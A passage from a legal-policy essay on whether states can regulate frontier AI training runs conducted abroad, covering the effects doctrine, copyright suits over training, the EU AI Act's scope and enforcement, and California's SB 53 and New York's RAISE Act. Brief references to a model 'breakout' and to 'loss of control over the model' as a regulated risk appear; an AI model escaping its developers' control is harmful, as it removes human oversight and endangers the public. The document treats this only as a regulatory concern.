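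Another part of international law does treat the two together. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, such as running a dangerous factory near a border. They define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, which fits C's worry well. However, they place the duty to prevent it on the state where the activity takes place and require that state to consult the states at risk. C could use the articles to press B to regulate the data centre, but they do not give C the power to regulate it.

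C also has to show that the effect is immediate, which largely depends on who acts between the training run and the harm. An American appeals court took a strict view in *United States v. LSL Biotechnologies* (2004). The government had challenged an agreement that kept an Israeli company from selling long-lasting tomato seeds in North America, arguing that it deprived Americans of better winter tomatoes. The seeds did not yet exist, and the court held that an effect is not direct if it depends on such uncertain developments. Other American courts have since required only a reasonably close causal link, but C would find even that hard to prove if the harm requires a thief to break into the data centre, a buyer to misuse the weights and an attack to succeed.

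The three variants therefore come out differently. The company that publishes its weights is the one against which the effects doctrine helps C most, since it may well have escaped the targeting tests. It intends people everywhere to have the model, and those who download it in C stand roughly where Lenovo stood, carrying the effect of a foreign decision into the market. If tests show that the model gives real help to someone building a weapon, harm in C is at least foreseeable. For the company that sells access, the doctrine could support a duty to guard the weights, provided that C has evidence that thieves want them and could use them. C's claim is weakest against the company that keeps its model in-house, although a breakout by the model would change that. (After incidents in 2026 the European Commission adopted an effects-based reading of the AI Act, which belongs with the discussion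 of unreleased models below.)

C might argue instead that the training run already affects it, because it has to spend money now to protect its hospitals and power stations. This argument is too broad. A government decides for itself what to spend on defence, so it could gain authority over anything abroad that it feared and spent money to guard against.

### If every state could regulate every run

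Even if C gets past these difficulties, a pandemic would threaten nearly every other country as much as C, so each of them could make the same claim over the run in B. Hand's worry in *Alcoa* applies more strongly here. In competition law, requiring a substantial effect limits which states can make a claim, since a vitamin cartel matters little in a country that buys few vitamins, but that requirement excludes almost no one when the danger is worldwide. The developer might face one state that demands its test results on biological weapons and another that forbids it to send them abroad.

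Merger control suggests that having many countries regulate the same foreign conduct is more workable than it sounds. More than a hundred countries review mergers, many of them between foreign companies, and a large deal may need clearance from dozens. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, although both companies were American and the American authorities had approved the deal. Business has continued despite these overlapping reviews. But most countries review a foreign merger only if the companies have enough sales or assets there, and a similar limit would exempt a developer that uses its AI only in-house.

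Comity is the usual reply to the objection, but how much it helps depends on which version a court adopts. Under the majority's approach in *Hartford Fire*, comity matters only if the company cannot obey both states. It would then not stop C from requiring tests that A and B do not, and any number of states could add requirements until two of them conflicted. A could also create a conflict deliberately. For example, a 1980 British law, passed largely in response to American antitrust cases, allows ministers to forbid companies to comply with foreign measures that threaten British trading interests.

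Scalia asked whether applying the law would be reasonable, using the factors in the 1987 Restatement. These include the conduct's link to the regulating state, the importance of the rule, what the company could justifiably expect and how strong other states' interests are. The importance of the rule would favor C, but C's weak link to the training would count against it. A could also argue that it deliberately left training unregulated to encourage its industry, and that this policy deserves as much respect as a statute. C's claim would be stronger if it accepted equivalent tests done under another state's law and applied its own rule only where no such tests had been done.

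Comity answers the objection only as far as regulating states choose to practise it, because each state would be judging its own restraint. In *Intel*, a court extended its reach without weighing other states' interests.

What C demands may matter more than how many other states have a similar claim. If fifty states each require a developer to test for dangerous abilities, one good set of tests could satisfy most of them. If each state instead requires its own approval before training starts, any one of them could block the training run. The risk of harm at home is a plausible basis for requiring tests, and perhaps for requiring protection of the weights, but a poor basis for a veto over training in another country.

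## Have courts applied national law to models trained abroad?

Copyright owners have done the most to make courts consider which country's law governs a training run. Developers have to copy enormous numbers of texts or pictures to train a model, and copyright law restricts copying. News publishers, songwriters and a photo agency have sued in countries where developers say none of the copying took place.

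Copyright owners can make three arguments against a model trained abroad. The first is that the copying during training broke the law of the country where they are suing, which works only if some of that copying happened there. The second is that the finished model contains a copy of their work, so bringing the model into the country means importing an unlawful copy. The third is that the model's answers reproduce their work for local users, regardless of how the model was made.

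### Copying during training

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London in 2023. Stability had trained Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions, on billions of images scraped from the internet. Getty said these included many of its photographs. But during the trial in 2025, Getty admitted that it had no evidence of any training in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025) and withdrew its claim about training. The High Court of Justice's judgment, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), therefore leaves open whether a developer may train on photographs without a licence. The judge later included wording to that effect in her order, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

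Stability is a British company, according to AIPPI's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, so Britain could have regulated its training abroad on the basis of nationality. But the British copyright statute gives owners exclusive rights only over acts done in the United Kingdom. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that British copyright law will not reach developers who train outside the country. Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) reports that Getty has a parallel suit in California alleging that Stability did some of the training in the United States. Getty can challenge the training itself there, but only under American law, which includes the fair use defence that helped Google defend its book scanning.

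In Ontario, a group of Canadian news organisations that includes the Toronto Star, The Globe and Mail and CBC sued OpenAI in November 2024 for scraping their websites to train its models. OpenAI asked the court to end the case, arguing that it had done the scraping and training outside Canada. Justice Kimmel refused in November 2025. The publishers needed only a good arguable case at this stage, and she found that they had one because OpenAI did business in Ontario and the dispute involved contracts made there. Those contracts were the websites' terms of use, which OpenAI had allegedly broken by scraping the sites. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that an American court would clearly be a better place for the case.

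Her ruling means that an Ontario court may hear the case against OpenAI. She left for the trial the question of whether Canada's Copyright Act covers copying on foreign computers. The publishers have some support from a 2004 dispute over music royalties, in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Act can cover an internet transmission with a real and substantial connection to Canada even if one end of it is abroad. A program that fetches a page from a server in Toronto might have such a connection, but the later processing of that page in an American data centre has a much weaker one.

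OpenAI made a similar objection in Delhi, where ANI, an Indian news agency, sued it in the same month that the Canadian publishers did. OpenAI told the High Court that its servers were outside India. The court set out four questions to decide: whether it has jurisdiction, whether storing ANI's material for training infringes copyright, whether using that material to answer users does, and whether a fair use exception applies. India's Copyright Act lets owners sue where they carry on business, which helps ANI get a hearing in Delhi but leaves open whether Indian law governs copies on American servers. By the end of 2025, the court had not ruled on its jurisdiction or on whether Indian law governs those copies.

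The EU's highest court may avoid the subject. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google's Irish subsidiary over the chatbot now called Gemini, and the Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges but does not bind them, recommended that they decline to answer those two. His opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026) found no support for the assumption that Google had trained on the company's articles. He also thought that training is not an "online use" of a press article, which is the only kind of use the publishers' right covers.

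Szpunar added that EU law generally permits training under an exception for text and data mining, according to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion. But he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. If the judges follow him, their first ruling on generative AI will not settle what EU copyright law means for training abroad.

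### A copy inside the model

Getty brought the overseas training back into its case through an old British rule against importing pirated goods. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an "infringing copy" if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Someone who imports, possesses or deals in such an article is liable if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. Stability had made the weights of Stable Diffusion available for download in Britain, and Getty argued that producing those weights in Britain would have infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

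The judge agreed that an "article" can be intangible, according to Wilkins (2025) in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, so the rule can apply to a downloaded file as well as to physical discs. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's images, as Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* explains. The model was therefore not an infringing copy, even if the developer used unlawful copies to make it.

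The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point because it was "both novel and important", according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy. The appeal went to the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). If Getty is right, British copyright standards could apply to a model's foreign training as soon as someone brings the weights into Britain. A court would then have to decide whether the training would have been lawful if it had taken place in Britain, the question Getty had to abandon at trial.

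A week after the London judgment, a regional court in Munich held that a model can itself be a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests, and the court concluded that the models had memorised them. It held that memorised lyrics are copies even when stored only as numbers in the model's parameters, and that the text and data mining exception does not cover them. OpenAI said it would appeal, according to Mills & Reeve.

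The two courts disagree less than it seemed from the headlines, because the English judge found that the model in the English case had never contained a copy, while the German judges found that OpenAI's models did. Once a court finds that a model contains a copy, training abroad gives the developer little protection. The copy is wherever the weights are, so a company that trains in Virginia and then loads the model onto a server in Frankfurt makes a copy in Germany. It could avoid making that copy by serving German users from computers elsewhere, but it would still be legally responsible for the chatbot's output to them.

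### What users receive

Rights owners have the least trouble with territory when they sue over a model's output, because users receive it in their own country. The Munich court found that reproducing the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers also infringed copyright, and it held OpenAI responsible rather than the users who had typed the prompts. The London court's finding against Stability was that images produced by some versions of Stable Diffusion infringed Getty's trade marks because they contained imitations of its watermarks.

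Szpunar likewise advises the Court of Justice to focus on the chatbot's answers in Like Company's case. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, the company complains that the chatbot, Gemini, summarised specific pages of its websites on request. Gemini can fetch web pages while composing an answer, and Szpunar sees no conflict with the principle of territoriality in applying EU law when it does so.

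Whether Google infringed the publisher's right would depend on whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall, and whether its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The wording matters because the right does not protect bare facts. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against it. The judges had not yet ruled when the opinion came out.

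Claims about a model's output can change how the model behaves without changing how anyone trains it. Getty also had a copyright claim over Stable Diffusion's pictures, but dropped it after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. Such a filter costs far less than a new training run, and it gives the copyright owner much of what a court could order about the output without changing the model's weights.

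### The EU's duty to have a copyright policy

The EU's legislators tried to deal with offshore training in the AI Act. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs from text and data mining, the automated analysis of works. EU law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for such mining, but owners can opt out of commercial mining by reserving their rights, for instance in a machine-readable notice on a website.

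Recital 106 adds that providers should comply wherever they do the copying for training, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU market by training under laxer copyright rules elsewhere. A recital is one of the numbered paragraphs that introduce an EU law and explain its purpose.

Abbamonte, a commentator who defends the recital, calls the duty a "market entry requirement". On this reading, the EU is setting a condition for offering a model in Europe, not governing copying in Virginia, and the Act applies to anyone who offers a model in Europe, wherever they are based. The lawyers Stieper and Denger go further and think EU copyright directives thereby directly bind companies outside the EU.

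In an earlier Wolters Kluwer blog post, *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, the Amsterdam copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais objects first that recitals are not binding. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that they can't create rights or duties, and only the recital mentions copying in other countries. He thinks the recital widens Article 53 when it should only explain it.

His other objection is that copyright is territorial, meaning that an owner has a separate right in each country. When legal systems conflict, EU rules apply the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. If a developer copies works in Virginia, American law governs the copying, and selling the finished model in France later does not make that copying an infringement in France. The developer would at most have broken the AI Act, and Quintais finds it odd to penalise a company for disregarding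 EU copyright law when it has obeyed all the copyright law that applied to it.

Other scholars have proposed compromises. Peukert suggests that the duty should depend on whether the provider scraped websites on servers in the EU. Quintais replies that ordinary territorial rules already produce this result, because scraping a European server is clearly connected to Europe. Rosati would apply EU law to copying abroad if the copying was functionally essential to a model that people in the EU can use. Quintais rejects this because copyright law and the AI Act both treat making a model and releasing it as separate activities.

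Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, traces much of the difficulty to the different purposes of the two laws. The AI Act is public law modelled on product safety, in which authorities impose duties on companies in the public interest. Copyright gives private owners rights that they enforce for themselves. (Meta and Google supported the project for which he wrote this policy brief, and both would benefit from his reading, though he says he worked independently.)

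His criticism of the drafting is convincing. Article 53 refers the provider to EU copyright law, which generally doesn't cover copying in Virginia, so the duty requires little for training abroad, where the legislators wanted it to apply. But this doesn't defeat the idea of a market entry requirement. The legislators could have written in the article itself that nobody may offer a model in the EU unless its developer respected European opt-outs wherever it did the copying. A company that broke such a rule by training abroad would fail to meet a condition of sale without infringing copyright.

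Even a well-drafted condition would not cover everyone who collects training data. Developers often train on collections that other organisations have scraped, such as Common Crawl's archive of web pages or LAION's image datasets. Article 53 does not apply to those organisations because they do not provide general-purpose models, and a developer may be unable to find out whether they honoured the opt-outs.

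The first draft of the EU's code of practice for such models, published in November 2024, was an attempt to close this gap by agreement. Companies that signed would check how a supplier had treated opt-outs before taking its data, wherever the scraping had happened. Quintais prefers this "voluntary extraterritoriality" because a company can promise to follow European standards abroad even if European law could not oblige it to. This approach depends on companies' willingness to sign.

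### The argument in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of Article 53(1)(c), though the House of Lords voted for one in January 2025. Its amendment to a data bill would have required developers with links to the United Kingdom to comply with British copyright law wherever they trained their models. The government opposed the amendment, and the House of Commons removed it.

Shemtov (2026), in *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, argues that Britain should not try again to apply its copyright rules to training overseas, which he thinks fits badly with international law and the territorial nature of copyright. He thinks the EU's attempt to regulate overseas training through market access has an uncertain legal basis and may not achieve its aims. He expects such a rule in Britain to discourage investment and restrict access to advanced AI.

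The argument for extending the rules starts from the result in *Getty*. British copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain may therefore need licences, while a competitor can train abroad on the same photographs and sell to the same British customers. The present law gives photographers little protection against training and gives developers a reason to put their data centres abroad. A rule that applied to every model sold in Britain would at least treat the two companies alike.

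Shemtov's economic objection seems to me stronger than his legal ones.

Britain can cite the model's sale in Britain as its link to the model, and it can avoid the drafting faults in the EU's rule. But Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and a developer can't easily remove British photographs from a model it has already trained. Some developers might keep the model out of Britain instead, though both sides can only guess how many.

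### From copyright to safety

State C can draw only limited lessons from these cases, because its safety statute would differ from copyright law in ways that mostly help C. Nearly all countries have agreed by treaty to protect one another's authors, so American law covers copying in Virginia even if British law does not. In the example, neither A nor B has a safety law for training, so no safety law would apply to the run if C's did not. C's legislature could also write a duty that covers training abroad, within the limits of international law, and its regulator would have no reason to ask whether another country's law governs instead.

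A regulator can also find out what happened more easily than a copyright owner can. Getty had no evidence of where Stability trained its model that would support its claim, and Szpunar saw no evidence that Google had used Like Company's articles at all. C could require every developer that sells a large model there to hand over its test records, and make failure to do so an offence in itself, so that it would not have to prove what happened in B. This works only against developers that C can reach, but copyright owners have the same problem.

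The British rule on infringing copies is the most useful template for C, particularly against the company that publishes its weights. It shows that a legislature can judge an imported thing by how it was made abroad, and the High Court has accepted that the thing can be a file. C could forbid anyone to host or supply a model in C if its developer had not tested it during training. The statute would have to refer expressly to the model's history, because a court that followed the reasoning in *Getty* would look for something in the model itself. Unlike memorised lyrics, which can be found in a model, a missing test leaves no trace in the weights. The rule would also fall mainly on people in C who host or supply the weights, and they may not know what the developer did.

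Rules about output work less well for safety than for copyright. If a chatbot recites a song, the harm is small, money can repair it, and the developer can block later requests. If a model explains how to make a pathogen, a single answer may be enough to cause serious harm. Filters also protect C only while the developer runs the model, since people who download the weights can remove the filters. And no rule about output would make the company guard its weights against thieves during training.

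Copyright law gives C almost no basis for regulating the company that keeps its model in-house. The only possible link to C is that the company may have scraped some of its training data from servers there. If it did, C would have a good claim to regulate the scraping, but it could hardly use a few million copied web pages to justify dictating how the company tests its model or secures its data centre in B.

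## Can a state make safe training a condition of selling there?

A government that cannot inspect a foreign factory can still decide what its own shops may sell. Many product rules cover the product itself, such as whether a car's brakes work, and an official can check the car when it arrives. Other rules cover how the product was made. Meat from a pig kept in a narrow crate looks like any other meat, so a rule about crates depends on records from the farm. A duty to test a model during training would likewise depend on records from the company that trained it. C's market-access condition would affect training at the data centre in B only if the company wanted to sell in C.

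World trade law has allowed some rules of this kind. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries whose fleets did not use nets that let sea turtles escape, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted that a country could, in principle, make imports depend on how foreigners fished, and noted that the turtles migrated through American waters. The United States still lost, because it had in effect required other countries to copy its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to accept foreign programmes that worked about as well, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. Access to a chatbot is a service, and services come under a different trade treaty, so the case is only an analogy for C. But it supports the idea that C should accept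 equivalent tests done under another state's law.

### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act is the most developed attempt to apply this method to frontier models. Article 2(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and does not mention where training happens. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name.

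Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples such as selling access through a programming interface, putting a chatbot on a website, or uploading the weights to a public repository from which people in the EU can download them. The company that publishes its weights is therefore covered even if it was not targeting Europe, which was its best defence under the targeting tests.

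The guidelines also cover developers that never supply Europe directly. For example, a developer might sell its model only to an app maker in Singapore, which builds it into an app and sells that app in France. The Commission treats the model as having reached the EU market along with the app, and the developer as its provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way". The app maker then becomes the provider and is responsible for a training run it did not carry out and may know little about.

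A provider's duties depend on how much computation was used to train its model. The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider can contest this by showing that the model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission will not accept the argument that good safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

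A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold. Developers allocate computing power well in advance, so under the Commission's guidelines they should estimate the total before the main training run starts. A company from A that plans to sell in Europe may therefore have to notify the Commission of a training run in B before it begins. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

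### Duties that begin with training

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt the copyright policy discussed above and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

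Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model among these risks.

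The Commission considers a model's life to begin when its main training run starts, and treats everything the developer later does to it as work on the same model. The developer must assess risks throughout that life. The security duty also lasts throughout, where appropriate, and it covers physical infrastructure, which for the company in the example is the data centre in B. The EU has thus attached both duties in C's statute, testing during training and guarding the weights, to the sale of a model.

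This only partly answers the earlier objection that a sale in October is a poor reason to regulate security in March. The Commission can reply that a seller should be able to account for a product's whole history, as a drug company must account for trials it ran abroad years earlier. That reply works for a developer that planned to enter the EU market, but not for a newcomer that decided to enter only after training. The Act's exemption for research before release makes it even harder to say what the newcomer should have done during training.

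Article 55 is short, and the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter agrees to write a framework for managing systemic risk and to run brief evaluations during training at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing. Before release, it must make a fuller assessment and send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It also agrees to protect unreleased weights from outside thieves and its own staff.

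A provider that does not sign the code of practice can show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that refused. The Commission has told companies that do not sign to expect more requests for information.

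It is hard to know how much the Code changed what the signatories do during training, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks and the Code's drafters borrowed heavily from that practice. The Code does let a regulator ask about promises that a company could once drop at will. But a condition of sale is only as demanding as the standard it enforces, and developers still make many of the important choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that they partly decide for themselves what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that the Act does not oblige them to disclose these as decisions.

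Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the EU market. The representative checks the technical documentation, supplies it to the AI Office and cooperates with investigations. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* says this ensures that someone within the EU's jurisdiction can always be held accountable. That slightly overstates the effect, since the fines for breaching these duties fall on the provider, and a representative can be a small firm that holds none of the provider's money.

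### What the Commission can do

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with or without outside experts, and require access through a programming interface or to the source code. Officials can do all of this from Brussels, without needing B's permission to enter the data centre. An evaluation shows what the finished model can do, but the Commission has to rely mainly on the developer's records to learn what happened during training. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best check on those records.

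Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Competition authorities often settle cases this way, and it may be the most promising way to change training, since a company can promise to do its next training run differently.

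A recall does not undo a model's training, but it works well when the company keeps the model on its own servers, because the company can switch off access for users in Europe. It works poorly when the weights have been published, because nobody can retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In September, after incidents involving AI agents, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of a recall, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026).

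The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaching a duty, withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a requested measure. (Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for withholding information or refusing access, but the official text has no such ceiling.)

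If the company from A has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3 percent of that, or €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3 percent of their turnover is less than €15 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

Whether such a fine makes the company comply depends on its revenue in that market. If the company's revenue in the EU is €4 billion a year, a €600 million fine is 15 percent of its annual revenue there, and it has a strong reason to stay and comply. If State C copies the formula but the company's revenue there is only €50 million a year, the maximum fine equals twelve years of local revenue. A fine that large is more likely to make the company leave C than change how it trains.

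A small staff has to do all this. The two AI Office units that enforce the Act employed 71 people when the office's powers took effect, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that deals with the risks of the most advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports an official figure of over 40 for that unit, most with technical backgrounds. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people should be supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

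*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has already complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. Forty people can read safety reports and ask a handful of companies hard questions, but they can hardly check independently what happened during every large training run abroad. The regime therefore depends on developers keeping honest records and fearing the consequences if they don't.

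### The pork case

American states face a constitutional limit that the EU does not. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and judges have long inferred from this that a state may not burden that trade too heavily or favour its own businesses. Producers have often argued that a state also may not control what happens in other states. The Supreme Court considered that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

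In 2018, California voters approved a law that bans the sale in the state of pork from breeding pigs kept in cruelly small spaces, or from their offspring. Each breeding pig must have at least 24 square feet. California imports nearly all of its pork, so the law mostly affects farmers in places such as Iowa and North Carolina. These farmers objected that the law would force them to change how they raised pigs for all their customers, because cuts from a single pig are sold in many states.

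All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch explained that in the older cases behind this idea, the Court had struck down laws that protected local firms from outside competition, whereas California's law treated Californian farmers no better than anyone else. The justices split five to four on the producers' other claim, that the law placed too heavy a burden on trade between states. Three of the five who ruled for California thought that judges have no way to weigh farmers' costs against a moral objection to cruelty. Four of the five, including two of those three, thought that the producers had not shown a large enough burden. The other four justices would have let the producers pursue the claim.

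The decision is good authority for a state law that forbids selling a model unless its developer tested it during training. Such a law would regulate sales inside the state and apply equally to local and out-of-state developers. It would also have a stronger purpose than the pork law, because a dangerous model could injure people in the state, whereas the pork law addressed the suffering of pigs elsewhere.

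The burden would be harder to defend. A farmer can set aside some animals for California and raise the rest as before, but a developer usually cannot afford a separate frontier training run for one state. A state that demanded a costly change to training would in practice set the rule for the whole country, and the four dissenters could then find a fifth vote. When the training happens abroad, the developer can also point out that the Supreme Court has sometimes been stricter about state laws that affect foreign trade, where it wants the United States to speak with one voice.

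### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but neither law forbids the sale of an untested one. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they secure unreleased weights and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

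Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act applies only where there is a connection to New York.

| | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | over 10^25 operations (presumption) | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations |
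| Revenue threshold | none | over $500 million for most duties | over $500 million |
| Connection with the territory | model placed on the EU market | none stated | model at least partly developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

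*Ross* protects these laws less directly than it would protect a ban on sales, because SB 53 applies to a company that has trained a large model, whether or not it sells anything in California. This hardly matters for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are headquartered in California, so the state can regulate them as local companies wherever they train. A foreign developer with Californian customers is in a position closer to that of the pork farmers, at least for the report it must publish when it releases a model.

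A foreign developer with no customers, staff or computers in California could escape SB 53. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished an earlier case in which Illinois had tried to regulate dealings outside the state between people who had no connection with it. A Californian judge would probably interpret SB 53 as requiring a connection with California rather than strike the law down. New York's legislature avoided the problem by writing such a requirement into its law, and a developer would meet it if people in New York can use its model.

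But the burden argument is weak against both laws, because they require much less than a rule mandating larger pens. Neither prescribes a particular test. A developer that trains in B has to state how it handles catastrophic risk and then follow that statement, which costs little compared with a frontier training run. The penalties are also low. For the smallest company above SB 53's revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

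The federal government has set out to challenge such laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, partly on the ground that some regulate beyond state borders. The order also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states and called for a national law to override conflicting state rules. Congress had shown little support for overriding state AI laws earlier that year, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

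An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To remove SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the administration has to persuade a court or Congress, and until it does, developers have to treat the laws as binding. After *Ross*, it cannot win in court merely by showing that a law changes what companies do in other states. It may have a stronger argument under the First Amendment, since both laws require companies to publish statements about their own products, and the order specifically mentions compelled disclosure. A federal statute would be more reliable, because Congress has the power to override state laws on interstate trade.

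### When a rule spreads

A condition of sale matters much more if companies follow it everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in 1995, after other states moved towards California's strict car emissions rules. The law professor Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper than making two versions of a product. Google, for example, adjusted its global operations to European data protection rules because it could not easily tell which users were European.

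Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* explains the five conditions in Bradford's theory. The market must be large enough that companies don't want to lose it. The government must want strict rules and be able to enforce them. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving whatever is regulated, and making separate versions must cost more than making a single compliant one.

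The AI Act's training duties meet most of these conditions. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them well off. A developer can't avoid the duties by moving its data centre, because they depend on where it sells. Risk assessment is also hard to divide by market. Once a developer has tested a model during training for its European customers, it has tested the model for everyone, and the same security measures at the data centre protect the weights from thieves wherever they intend to misuse them. Enforcement is the weakest condition because the AI Office is small.

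Developers can confine a measure to one region much more easily if they add it late in production. They can train one model, then put a stricter filter on the European version or leave out a feature there. Josephson calls this late forking, meaning that the two versions separate after the developer has done the expensive work. If a rule forces an early change, for example in the training data, keeping a different version for the rest of the world would require a second training run, so companies would rather comply everywhere.

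Late forking is one reason Josephson doubted that a Californian rule based on training compute would spread. In an August 2022 paper, Josephson put the chance of a California effect at about 20 percent for a rule requiring safety features in any model trained with more than a set number of operations. The estimate was about 80 percent each for a rule based on personal information in training data and a rule based on how risky the model's use is. These are one author's estimates for three hypothetical laws, not the share of such laws that will spread.

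Part of Josephson's reasoning is now out of date. Josephson searched for public support for regulating models by size, found almost none, and counted this against the compute rule. Three years later, California enacted a law with a compute threshold, and New York followed with a similar one, a small example of the California effect among legislatures.

Josephson was also concerned that a developer could sell California a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training, before the computing used passed the threshold. This could get around a rule that applies only to the model on sale, but not SB 53, which covers the developer as soon as it has started to train a large enough model. Selling a snapshot also looks commercially unattractive, since Californian customers would get a weaker product than everyone else and could switch to a competitor. The 20 percent estimate therefore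 seems too low for a rule like SB 53, though such a rule may spread easily mainly because it requires so little.

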